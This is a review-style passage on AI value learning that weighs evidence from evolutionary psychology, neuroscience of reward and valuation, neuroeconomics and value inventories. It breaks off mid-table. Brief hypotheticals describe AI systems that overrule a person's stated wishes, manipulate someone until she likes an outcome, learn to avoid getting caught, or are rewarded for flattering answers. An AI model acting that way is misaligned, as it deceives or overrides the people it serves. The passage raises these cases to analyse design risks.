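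This definition depends too much on evolutionary history to be a good target for value learning. Steven Pinker argued in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that music is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. If he is right, music is not an adaptation, and a strict reading of the definition would leave it out, even though people who love music would not care about it any less after learning this.

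The account of error comes from *mismatch theory*, which holds that adaptations can misfire when the environment changes faster than selection can follow. People evolved mostly as hunter-gatherers, so their liking for sugar and fat misfires now that both are cheap and plentiful. The theory helps a designer by predicting trouble wherever modern life supplies something that used to be rare. But it measures misfiring against fitness, so contraception is as much a mismatch as diabetes. To treat diabetes as a problem and contraception as a benefit, the designer has to ask what people want on reflection or what is good for them. The post does this too, observing that people who like sugar also don't want to die and recommending that designers consult something like CEV when evolved preferences do serious harm.

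The post also claims that moral intuitions are weaker than a utility function because they give only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose a city could be free but quarrelsome, orderly but strict, or dead. Shared intuitions rank both living cities above the dead one but do not rank the living cities against each other. A utility function is compatible with this ordering if it gives a higher number to the better outcome in every ranked pair. For the three cities in that order, scores of 3, 2 and 0 are compatible, as are 2, 3 and 0, but 0, 0 and 1 are not. An AI could therefore satisfy the definition with either of the first two utility functions, which would lead it to build very different cities. The post regards the remaining options as good design choices, but someone still has to choose between them.

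RogerDearnaley concedes that much of evolutionary psychology is now plausible "just-so" hypotheses, and that finishing the project would mean nearly solving the field. Commenters on the post raise further difficulties.

One commenter argued that human values conflict so badly that nobody can equate them with what is right. The reply was that the definition covers only values that the great majority share. The commenter answered that a useful account of value has to let people make decisions, and that political disputes split people closer to evenly. This objection succeeds against using evolutionary values as a complete target, but it is much weaker against using them as a check, because nearly everyone would want an AI to reject the dead city.

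The same commenter warned that values taken from evolution would favour one's own tribe, since concern for all humanity developed late and is unusual. RogerDearnaley agreed about the ancestral past, but replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, people should now treat the whole species as the tribe. That is a good reason for wider concern, but it is based on the consequences of tribalism today and does not depend on evolutionary psychology.

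The sharpest exchange was about whether AI systems deserve moral weight. The post classes an AI as a tool, like a beaver's dam, and argues that sympathy for one misapplies instincts that evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. It calls this sympathy maladaptive, like eating too much sugar. Another commenter replied that, by their own moral intuitions, a sentient being's suffering matters whatever evolution favours, and that people could store such systems safely until they could treat them well. This reply points to an inconsistency in the post. If human values are evolved preferences, sympathy for whatever appears to suffer may be one of them, and dismissing it as maladaptive means judging it by fitness instead. The post also warns that powerful AI systems with rights could endanger humanity, but that warning doesn't depend on the evolutionary argument.

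A third reader said the proposal is more a continuation of CEV than a replacement for it, because evolved values still have to be extrapolated to new situations. RogerDearnaley largely agreed and said the word "alternative" in the title was an oversimplification.

### Kin detection and incest aversion

Research on siblings shows how useful an evolutionary hypothesis can be when it makes specific predictions. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, so selection should favour avoiding sex with siblings. It should also favour helping them, since they share many genes. Both require some cue to who is a sibling, because people can't see genes. In 1891 the Finnish sociologist Edward Westermarck suggested that living closely together in early childhood is such a cue, and that people who do so later feel no sexual interest in each other.

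Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested a more detailed version in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007). They surveyed roughly 600 people about their childhoods and siblings. Participants reported favours they had done for a sibling and whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling. They also reported how disgusting they found the thought of sex with the sibling and how wrong they judged incest between other people.

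The researchers predicted that people use two cues to identify siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child cannot have seen this with an older sibling, and has to rely on the number of years they live together. As expected, the answers showed that years together predicted both helpfulness and disgust when people had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, and made little difference when they had.

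Teaching alone does not easily explain this result. Parents who teach that incest is wrong have no obvious reason to make the lesson depend on how long siblings have lived together, and only for younger siblings, or to link it to kidney donation. However, the study relied on memory and hypothetical questions. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2016) later ran six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. They again found that the two cues predicted help for siblings, and that seeing one's father care for the baby had no effect.

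The older evidence is better known but less reliable. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people raised on Israeli kibbutzim, where children grew up in communal peer groups. Only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those couples had been together throughout their first six years. But the children in each group were close in age, and men often marry younger women, so marriages within a group might have been rare anyway. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people raised on kibbutzim for a 2009 paper and found some attraction between peers and little of the strong aversion that Westermarck's hypothesis predicts.

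Arthur Wolf studied Taiwanese families that took in a small girl and later married her to their son. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. Families often treated the adopted girls badly, which could explain some of the difference, although the difference was greatest for girls who arrived youngest.

The studies support an inborn response to certain childhood cues, with better evidence for its effect on helping than for the strength of the sexual aversion. They also suggest that a designer should describe the drive as a response to those cues rather than to genetic relatedness. A woman who grew up with an adopted sister may care for her as for any sister, while a genetic sister she first met at forty may feel like a stranger. A value learner that relied on DNA records to identify family relationships would get both cases wrong.

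### Morality as cooperation

The theory of *morality as cooperation* covers much more ground. Oliver Scott Curry, an anthropologist, and his colleagues argue that moral rules are biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems in which people gain by working together. From game theory, the mathematical study of interacting choices, they derive seven kinds of behaviour that people should regard as good wherever they occur:

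- helping kin
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's possessions.

Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They took 60 societies from a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of the societies they studied. The sample is spread across the world's cultural regions to avoid counting closely related cultures many times. Coders read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 moral judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most societies, though not all seven appeared in every society.

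Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the study in *Moral Universals* (2024). They built a dictionary of words associated with each behaviour and used software to count those words in ethnographies of another 196 societies. Again, most of the seven behaviours appeared in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people obtained their food. They checked the software's results against the earlier hand coding. Counting words can show that people in a society talk about bravery, but it is a cruder way than hand coding to find out whether they approve of it.

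The figure of 961 out of 962 is weaker support than it sounds. The prediction that people nowhere condemn helping their relatives is a safe one, and several rival theories share it. A designer also can't infer from the figure that morality consists only of cooperation, because the coders looked only for the seven behaviours. Many societies have rules about food and bodily purity, and moral foundations theory, a rival account, treats purity as a basic moral concern. A universal rule also need not be inborn, because societies that face the same problem can each invent a solution, as every society with pots has invented some way of making them watertight.

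The list is well supported as a vocabulary, whichever explanation is right. The household robot should be able to represent that the woman cares about keeping a promise or not shaming her family. But the studies don't show how to weigh these values against each other. If she has promised to cover a colleague's shift and her mother falls ill, both duties are good according to the theory, and the robot needs evidence about her to know which she would put first.

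### Objections and replies

Some evolutionary hypotheses can be tested, although critics often complain that evolutionary psychologists invent untestable stories about the past. The sibling researchers predicted a pattern in living people that nobody would expect without the theory, and the pattern could have failed to appear. The complaint does apply to explanations that only fit facts their proposers already knew. Anyone can explain a liking for gossip, or a dislike of it, by imagining a prehistoric benefit. Such explanations should carry no weight in a value learner.

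Uncertainty about ancestral environments is harder to overcome, because small details can change which drives selection favours. In the box simulation, an open box closed with probability 0.1 at each step, so an agent that waited beside it would wait ten steps on average. Walking to the other box took less time, and the best reward function made agents run back and forth between the two. Singh and colleagues chose the probability to get this result. At 0.5, the average wait would have been two steps, and staying put would probably have been better. Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for human prehistory, but a designer can still rely on claims that depend only on the least disputed facts about it, such as that infants depended on care for years and that mothers nursed their own babies.

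Culture also evolves. People copy successful neighbours and pass on rules that are not encoded in genes, and these rules can change within a few generations. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports how people in 15 small-scale societies played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The average offer ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum across societies. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation to make a living. An evolutionary psychologist can reply that selection gave people a capacity for fairness that adjusts to local conditions. RogerDearnaley allows for conditional values of this kind, such as a greater concern for social cohesion in people who grew up in danger. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the evolutionary account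 predicts that the woman will care about fairness without predicting much about what she will consider fair.

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (July 2022), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, questioned how genes could directly specify values that depend on learned concepts. He argued, roughly, that a gene can help build a circuit that responds to sweetness because the taste receptors are in a predictable place. But each child learns a concept such as death or family from experience, and the connections that encode it vary from brain to brain, so the genome has no way to locate them and attach a feeling to them. Turner concluded that the genome probably specifies fairly simple rewards and a way of learning, and that most adult values develop from these over a person's life.

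If Turner is right, a value learner should not expect to find a long list of detailed values that everybody inherits. The reply is that selection can use a simple cue in place of the concept. RogerDearnaley suggests in the comments that people seem to be born able to recognise snakes as a category, but not afraid of them, and learn very quickly from others which ones to fear. The sibling research partly fits this pattern, since years of living together can stand in for the concept of a sister. The other cue is more awkward for Turner, because a child who sees her mother nursing a baby must already know who her mother is. Inborn responses may therefore build on concepts that nearly every child learns early and in much the same way. Even so, genes could not directly specify most of what adults care about, such as a career or a religion.

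A philosophical objection applies even if the evolutionary explanation of a value is correct. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider the implications for AI of *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which cast doubt on a value because of its origins. If selection would have made people favour their own group whether or not this was right, then the fact that they do so is poor evidence that it is right. The objection will not persuade somebody who thinks that values are simply what people care about. But a designer who hopes to find out what people ought to value cannot treat an evolutionary explanation as an endorsement, and sometimes the explanation will count against the value.

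### Turning a claim into a starting estimate

Evolutionary claims are most useful for suggesting what to look for and setting a prior. Suppose the household robot has to guess whether the woman would want it to interrupt her work when her younger sister needs help. A designer could proceed in five steps.

1. State the claim as a cue and a drive, without mentioning fitness. Here, people who saw their mother care for a newborn sibling tend to care about that sibling's welfare.
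2. Check that the claim has passed a test that rival explanations would have failed. The pattern of the two cues is such a test.
3. Estimate how likely the woman is to want the interruption if the claim holds for her, and how likely without it. Call these p₁ and p₀.
4. Choose a number c for the chance that the claim is true and applies to this decision, and start the robot at c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀.
5. Revise the estimate with evidence about her, and revise c with evidence from many people.

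With invented values of 0.85 for p₁, 0.5 for p₀ and 0.6 for c, the robot starts with a 71% estimate that the woman wants to be interrupted. The sister then asks for help three times, and each time the woman tells the robot to take a message. If each refusal is three times as likely from someone who does not want to be interrupted as from someone who does, the estimate drops to about 8%.

The fifth step tests the claim itself. Suppose that robots in ten homes learn that six of ten people with the right childhood cue want such interruptions. That result is about five times as likely if the true rate is 50% as if it is 85%, so c falls from 0.6 to about 0.23, and the next robot starts at 58%.

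A designer should drop the claim if c keeps falling, or if a plain survey of what people want predicts new cases just as well. It is also a bad sign if the claim's defenders respond to each failed prediction by adding a new detail about prehistoric life. The designer should also remove the claim if the robot starts using it to overrule people. For example, suppose the woman explains that she and her sister fell out years ago, but the robot attributes her refusals to a mismatch between her instincts and modern life. The robot is then treating the claim as a target for her to meet instead of a prior about what she wants.

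## Using evidence from the brain

Many combinations of values and errors can explain the same behaviour, so a value learner needs independent evidence of how people learn and choose. Neuroscience can supply some of it. Researchers have found brain activity that resembles several of the quantities reinforcement learning uses, such as reward and value. Much of the best evidence comes from monkeys and rodents working for juice or sugar, so a designer has to check what researchers measured, and in which species, before applying the findings to people.

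### Dopamine and prediction errors

Certain neurons deep in the brain release the chemical dopamine in brief bursts. According to the leading theory, these bursts encode a *prediction error*, the difference between how well things turned out and how well the animal expected them to turn out. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, uses this error to correct its estimates of value. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives a formula that in simpler notation is

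δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for moving from state s to the next state s′, V is the current estimate of value and γ is the discount factor. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

Suppose an oven timer rings shortly before the woman with the household robot gets her cake. The cake scores 3, she has learned to expect 2 when the timer rings, and nothing of value follows the cake. When the cake arrives, the error is δ = 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. If she adjusts her expectation by half of each error, it rises to 2.5. Once it reaches 3, the cake causes no error, but the ring, which she cannot predict, causes an error of 3 (with γ = 1). If the timer then rings and no cake comes, the error is −3.

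Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. Before training, the neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue that predicted the juice and no longer responded to the juice itself, and their firing dipped if the juice did not come. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues review imaging studies that found similar signals in people, in the ventral striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Imaging measures changes in blood oxygen, so this evidence is indirect. Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues (2009) recorded from single neurons in ten patients during surgery for Parkinson's disease and found responses to unexpected financial gains and losses in a card game. The theory still has rivals. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued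 from experiments on mice that dopamine release fits a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its cause.

Cake that the woman fully expects causes no burst, however much she would miss it, so the size of a burst doesn't show how valuable something is. Mineault and colleagues suggest working backwards to the reward by rearranging the formula as r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′). They caution that dopamine neurons carry several kinds of signal, which also change with the animal's internal state and over time.

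Neither behaviour nor an experienced learner's prediction errors reveal whether the rewards include an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for some function Φ of the state. The addition lowers each value V(s) by Φ(s), so the extra terms cancel in the prediction errors. The woman's errors would look the same if she loved the ring of the timer for its own sake and cared about the cake only in that she hated its absence. Researchers could tell these cases apart using recordings from her first few evenings, because a woman who loves cake would at first respond to the cake and not to the timer. Prediction errors are therefore most informative while someone is still learning, or when researchers have a separate estimate of what the person expects.

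### Value signals in the prefrontal cortex

A second group of signals appears in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and in the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) offered monkeys different juices in different amounts. If a monkey is as happy with three drops of apple juice as with one drop of grape, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. Some orbitofrontal neurons fired in proportion to value on this scale, whichever juice was on offer.

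The human evidence comes mostly from imaging. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) lists studies that link orbitofrontal activity to what people will pay, and ventromedial activity to the value of several categories of goods. Many researchers call this kind of shared value signal a common currency. In principle, a value learner could use it to compare cake, money and an evening with a friend without asking the person to choose between them.

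Todd Hare and colleagues (2009) studied a case similar to the woman and her cake. They asked dieters to rate foods for taste and for health, then scanned their brains as they chose what to eat. Ventromedial activity reflected both ratings in dieters who showed self-control, but only taste in the others. The signal seems to follow the choice a person is about to make, including one they may regret. If the robot could read it at ten in the evening, it would learn that the woman is going to eat the cake, but not whether she is giving in to temptation.

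Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that the brain computes economic values at all. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), they point out that an animal can choose without giving each option a number. It might compare the options one feature at a time, or learn directly which action to take. They also argue that brain activity that rises with value may reflect something else that rises too, such as attention or detailed expectations about the outcome. If they are right, the woman's brain contains no stored value for cake that a learner could read, and any number it estimated might hold only for the options in front of her.

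One reply comes from experiments that change the activity instead of only recording it. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) applied weak electrical currents to the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys and shifted their choices between juices as if the value of particular offers had gone up. Stronger currents made the choices more erratic. This is good evidence that the region helps to produce such choices, although a process that compared the features of the offers without combining them into a single number might respond similarly.

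A value learner can still use numbers to summarise choices, as economists do, whether or not any neuron encodes them. But this gives up the main reason for looking at the brain, which was to find out something we can't learn from choices alone.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues showed that an animal can want something without liking it. They measured liking by the faces rats make. Much like human babies, rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. After the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, rats made no effort to eat and would have starved without being fed, yet they still licked their lips when sugar was placed in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food but showed no more sign of liking it. Liking seems to depend on other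 circuits, including small clusters of neurons that respond to opioids.

The evidence in people is less direct, because researchers have to rely mainly on what participants report. Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop compulsive gambling or shopping when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, which fits the idea that dopamine can raise wanting on its own.

Sotala describes an experiment in which rats that disliked very salty water began to want it when researchers deprived them of salt. They wanted it before tasting it in that state, so they cannot have learned its new value by temporal-difference learning, which changes an estimate only after experience. The brain must also be able to recalculate what something is worth from the state of the body. A learner that measured the woman's desire for bread before dinner should therefore not assume that the measurement still applies after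 she has eaten.

Strong craving is poor evidence of enjoyment. The household robot can apply this lesson without a brain scan by asking the woman after she has eaten the cake whether she enjoyed it, and comparing her answers over several weeks with how often she asks for more.

Sotala goes further and gives liking priority in his definition of values. But wanting in Berridge's sense is a pull triggered by cues such as the smell of cake, and a designer has to distinguish it from a considered desire. A father who gets up at three in the morning to comfort his baby feels no craving and may not enjoy it, but he wants to do it in a sense that a value learner should respect. Neither of Berridge's measurements covers this case.

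### Emotion systems shared by mammals

Instead of a single quantity such as value, a designer could start from a set of emotions. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that a value learner take its first assumptions about people from emotion systems that all mammals share, and then refine them by observing people. They regard the rest of human values as the product of human thought and culture. Their list comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who wrote the names in capitals to mark them as brain systems:

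| System | What it drives | Where Panksepp located it |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring, and searching for food or shelter | Dopamine pathways around the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
| RAGE | Attacking a particular threat | Parts of the amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey |
| FEAR | Freezing, then fleeing | Other parts of the same three regions |
| LUST | Courtship and mating | Hypothalamus |
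| CARE | Looking after the young and other loved ones | Hypothalamus and the oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Distress at separation | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area and anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Friendship and practising skills | Midline thalamus, less precisely |

Sarma and Hay illustrate the need for such a list with a domestic robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. A robot that began with CARE among its assumptions would at least consider that the family might love the animal. It would still have to learn which animals they love, and Sarma and Hay note that on a farm an animal can be both companion and food. They expect better starting assumptions to let an AI learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They do not test this or give numerical weights to systems such as CARE. They suggest running inverse reinforcement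 learning on videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the inferred goals. The results would depend on the behaviour model assumed for each species.

Panksepp relied largely on experiments that stimulated animals' brains. Electrical currents in certain areas below the cortex set off whole patterns of behaviour, such as attack or flight, and animals would work to switch some of these currents on and others off. Young rats whose cortex he had removed soon after birth still played. Later work with more precise methods supports part of his account. Dayu Lin and colleagues (2011) used light to activate a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice then attacked females and even an inflated glove.

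The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs emotions such as fear and anger, rather than having built-in circuits for them. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain continually registers whether the body feels good or bad and calm or stirred up, and makes sense of these feelings with concepts that people learn from those around them. A racing heart may become fear before an exam and excitement before a party. She accepts that animals have circuits for freezing or attacking, but denies that these circuits are emotions, since in people fear and freezing can each occur without the other.

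Several findings support her. Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues (2012) pooled many human imaging studies and found no brain region that responded consistently to one emotion and to no other. Maria Gendron and colleagues (2014) asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles by feeling, and their piles did not match the categories that Western researchers had taken to be universal. Stimulating the same brain site can also produce different behaviors. In 1968, Elliot Valenstein and colleagues made rats eat by stimulating a site in their brains, then took the food away. When they kept stimulating that site, many of the rats began to drink or gnaw wood instead.

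Panksepp's defenders can reply that scanners blur the small clusters of neurons that matter, and that few people feel real rage while being scanned. This reply is fair, but it means human imaging provides little positive support for the seven systems. His table raises the same problem, since the hypothalamus appears in four of the seven rows.

On balance, the animal evidence is strong enough to use the list as a vocabulary of needs and tendencies, including the need for company and the distress of separation. It does not justify a system that scans the woman's brain or face, classifies her as angry and acts on that label. Both sides agree that animals and people have good and bad feelings of some kind, and Sotala's definition of values requires little more than that.

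### Values as concepts charged with feeling

Sotala starts from the idea that an animal needs to recognise situations in which reward is close, and so forms concepts that group these situations together even when they look different. He cites a DeepMind AI system that learned to play Atari games and came to represent positions of similar value in similar ways. He suggests that in people, such concepts become linked to *affect*, a good or bad feeling, and so become things that people value for their own sake. If the woman had many happy childhood meals with her sister, the idea of dinner with her sister may now feel good whatever they eat.

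Affect has several properties that a value function should have. It changes with circumstances, as when a familiar street feels threatening at night. It also spreads backwards from a situation to those that lead to it. Someone afraid of snakes may refuse trips to the zoo, and later grow anxious about any conversation that might lead to an invitation. Temporal-difference learning similarly passes value back to earlier states. Sotala also cites a survey of American adults whose feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. This evidence makes his proposal plausible, but it does not rule out the possibility that people feel good about things because they already value them.

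A learner that used this definition would first identify what a particular person finds rewarding, such as food, company or a sense of competence. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how much reward she would get from living with it and predict how she would come to feel about it.

The last step is risky because the learner could make almost any outcome score well by changing the person until she liked it. To prevent this, Sotala would have the learner evaluate its own actions by her present values, so it could not rewrite her brain if she would disapprove. He would allow gentler nudges towards values that are easier to satisfy, if her present values endorse them. This safeguard depends heavily on the learner's estimate of what she endorses, which it would have to infer from the same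 map of feelings.

Sotala acknowledges that his framework would not have predicted that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favouring the greatest total benefit. The brain may also have several systems for learning values, and he does not explain how they interact when values conflict. For example, if the woman feels warmly about cake at night and coldly in the morning, a map of her feelings would include both without showing which should take priority.

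### Human reward functions as a target

Butlin considers focusing on the reward function from which people learn their values, rather than on the learned values. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are probably innate rewards, and injury and illness innate penalties. People learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends because of such rewards. The reward function is the most fundamental of a person's values, since the others depend on that person's experiences.

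This target does fairly well on Butlin's test of whether a high-scoring life is a good one. A high-reward life would have plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering, as long as the social rewards require real friends. Knowledge and achievement are less obviously included, but some researchers explain part of people's interest in exploring and playing by treating progress in learning as a reward in itself. If they are right, a high-reward life would also include learning and developing abilities. This counts strongly in the target's favour, because an apparently crude set of drives could lead to much of what philosophers think makes a life good.

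Butlin then gives three reasons for pessimism:

- It is unclear where the agent ends. In standard reinforcement learning the reward arrives from outside the agent, but an animal has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concludes that the learning agent is only a part of the mind, and everything else, including the rest of the brain, is its environment. On this view, electrical stimulation of the brain could produce a high-reward life.
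- It is uncertain how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is the reward, then any very pleasant life scores highly, including one inside the experience machine. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, the machine would produce the signal without the reward.
- People may not have a single reward function. Most researchers accept that people learn values through several systems, which may use different rewards. Some doubt that reinforcement learning is a good model of human choice at all, in which case people may have no reward function.

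A designer could address the first problem by counting only events outside the body as rewards, so that brain stimulation scores zero. But this would also exclude relief from pain, and recordings of neurons don't show which events should count. Further research on liking may solve the second problem, though the designer would still have to decide whether a false signal of friendship has any value.

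The third problem is the most serious for anyone estimating a reward function in practice. Mineault and colleagues describe human rewards as having many components, including food, sleep, affection and recognition, which change over a lifetime. Many are also *homeostatic*, meaning that they shrink as the body's need is met. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty woman, but much less so once she has drunk enough. This makes some absurd outcomes less likely, since a system could not earn unlimited reward by supplying water. But if the system counted the relief of drinking and left out the discomfort of thirst, it could earn more reward by letting her go thirsty more often.

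Even a correct reward function can conflict with what a person wants on reflection. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would produce high reward, but their learned values lead them to refuse it. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, in effect changing their own rewards. A value learner that promoted reward would work against what these people want.

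### From a brain measurement to what is good for someone

Economists have long disagreed about whether brain data can show that a choice was bad for the person who made it. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that it cannot. They said that economic models make predictions only about choices, so brain scans cannot refute them. They added that economists who say a policy makes someone better off mean that the person would choose it, and do not claim to measure happiness or to act as therapists.

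The neuroeconomist Colin Camerer replied that two models may fit the same past choices but predict different future ones, and that evidence about how people make choices can help decide between them. This reply is convincing for value learning, where the difficulty is that several models fit the same choices. Gul and Pesendorfer's point about welfare is harder to answer. Judging that a person's choice was bad for her requires a standard other than the choice itself, and a brain scan does not provide one.

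The economist Douglas Bernheim takes a position between the two. His *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2009) is sceptical of many claims for brain data but sees some uses for it. In work with Antonio Rangel, he keeps choice as the basis of welfare but sets aside choices that people made while misperceiving their situation. When an American visitor to London looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, the choice doesn't show a wish to be hit. Evidence about attention or memory could identify less obvious cases. If it showed that the smell of cake makes the woman overestimate how much she will enjoy eating it, the robot could give less weight to her requests at night and more to another of her own choices, the shopping list she wrote that morning.

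Zhu turns these arguments into four conditions for using neural evidence in judgements about welfare:

1. The measurement has to track the quantity it is supposed to, across tasks and people, and fit that quantity better than the alternatives. Teams can reach different conclusions from the same scans, so this condition is demanding.
2. The model of choice has to be specific enough for the data to distinguish it from rivals with different implications for welfare.
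3. Whoever draws the conclusion has to state what they count as welfare and defend it.
4. The use has to be practical and fair, with a plan for uncertainty and for differences between people.

Smoking shows how much the second condition requires. On one theory, smokers follow a consistent plan that takes future harm into account. On another, cues prompt them to buy cigarettes against their long-term interests. Zhu points out that both theories can predict the same smoking behavior, response to price changes and stated wish to quit. They imply different prediction errors, so brain recordings could in principle distinguish them. Researchers have mostly scanned people looking at pictures of cigarettes, and have not measured these errors while people decide whether to buy.

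In Zhu's account, the British government made its case for the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 without any neural measurement. It counted deaths and illnesses avoided, and it would have had to choose that standard itself even with better brain data. Zhu adds that brain data are unnecessary when behaviour already shows how large a bias is. The four conditions are a proposal, and nobody has yet used them to audit a body of published research. They are still a useful filter for designers, because a value learner that interprets a signal from the striatum as "good for her" fails the third condition however good the recording is.

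### Plans and results in AI research

Mineault and colleagues review proposals to infer the brain's goals and use them to make AI safer. One method is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see whose internal activity best matches brain recordings, in the hope of learning which task the brain is performing. The results are discouraging. Scores on a group of standard comparisons for vision barely improved in six years. In language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well in people who spoke only English. The listeners were not translating German, so a good match does not identify the brain's goal.

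Research on songbirds has gone better. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire more when its own song comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse, and researchers have traced this signal to areas that learn the tutor's song. This is one of the few cases in which they can follow how a learned goal becomes rewarding. Mineault and colleagues suggest that other intrinsic rewards, including some in people, may work in a similar way. They recommend combining brain recordings with inverse reinforcement learning, a combination researchers have hardly tried.

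Mineault and colleagues summarise a more ambitious plan from Byrnes. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, roughly 96% of it by his estimate, and a small steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. He wants researchers to work out the drives behind compassion and cooperation, edit them and build them into AI systems.

In recent writing on reward design, Byrnes argues that human social drives respond to thoughts as well as events. A person may feel pride from imagining a friend's approval, or distress at the thought of a friend suffering far away. By contrast, he expects AI systems rewarded only for behaviour somebody can observe to learn to avoid getting caught. His account of how the brain does this is a hypothesis, and he has not produced a working reward function. His work also has a different purpose from value learning.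 An AI with human-like compassion might care about someone without knowing what that person wants.

Donoso proposes training large AI models directly on human brain data. People would rate a model's answers, as they do now, while a scanner or a cap of electrodes recorded their brain activity. For a request x and an answer y, training would then aim for a high average value of

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

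Here r is the score predicted from people's ratings, and B, weighted by α, is a signal from brain regions involved in valuation. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes the model's policy π for drifting too far from an earlier version, π_ref. Since nobody could scan people's brains as they responded to every possible answer, a second model would have to predict B for new answers.

Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, hopes that B would capture parts of human values that ratings miss, but it might also capture the wrong parts. Suppose people rate an accurate answer at 1.2 and a flattering one at 1.0, but the brain signal is 0.3 for the accurate answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. With α = 1 and no difference in the last term, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.8 to 1.5. That is an improvement only if B measures something people would endorse. Donoso presents the formula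 as an illustration and reports no experiment with it.

In the closest experiment so far, a small one, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten healthy young adults, each of whom judged 130 AI-generated images as satisfying or not (*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*). Their best decoder predicted these judgements from the recordings with about 81% accuracy. It worked best on activity from one to two seconds before people pressed a button to give their judgement, which suggests that it was not simply detecting the movement. In a second stage, when the decoder detected dissatisfaction, the system rewrote the request and generated a new image. Zhang and colleagues report that people were more satisfied on average than in the baseline settings.

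Donoso cites this experiment as possible early support for using brain signals to align AI, but it left the image model unchanged, so it does not test the training proposal. The decoder learned from people's own judgements, so at best it reproduces them. That could be valuable for people who cannot speak or type, whom Zhang and colleagues hope to help, but none of them took part. The researchers also dropped trials in which people gave inconsistent judgements, so accuracy would probably be lower when people are unsure what they want, which is when a value learner most needs help. To test Donoso's idea, researchers would have to train one model on ratings alone and another on ratings plus brain signals, then ask people some weeks later which had served them better.

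## Using psychological inventories of values and moral concerns

Psychologists usually find out what people value by asking them. An *inventory* is a fixed set of questions with rules for turning the answers into scores. It costs far less than a brain scan, and researchers have given the best-known inventories to tens of thousands of people in dozens of languages. A value learner could use the scores as a vocabulary for describing values or as a starting estimate of what people value, provided that the scores measure what their names suggest.

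### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, derives them from three requirements of human survival: the needs of the body, coordination with other people, and the welfare of groups. Everyone faces these requirements, so he expects people in every culture to recognise the same values. His original theory has ten:

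| Group | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up cultural or religious customs |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
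| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
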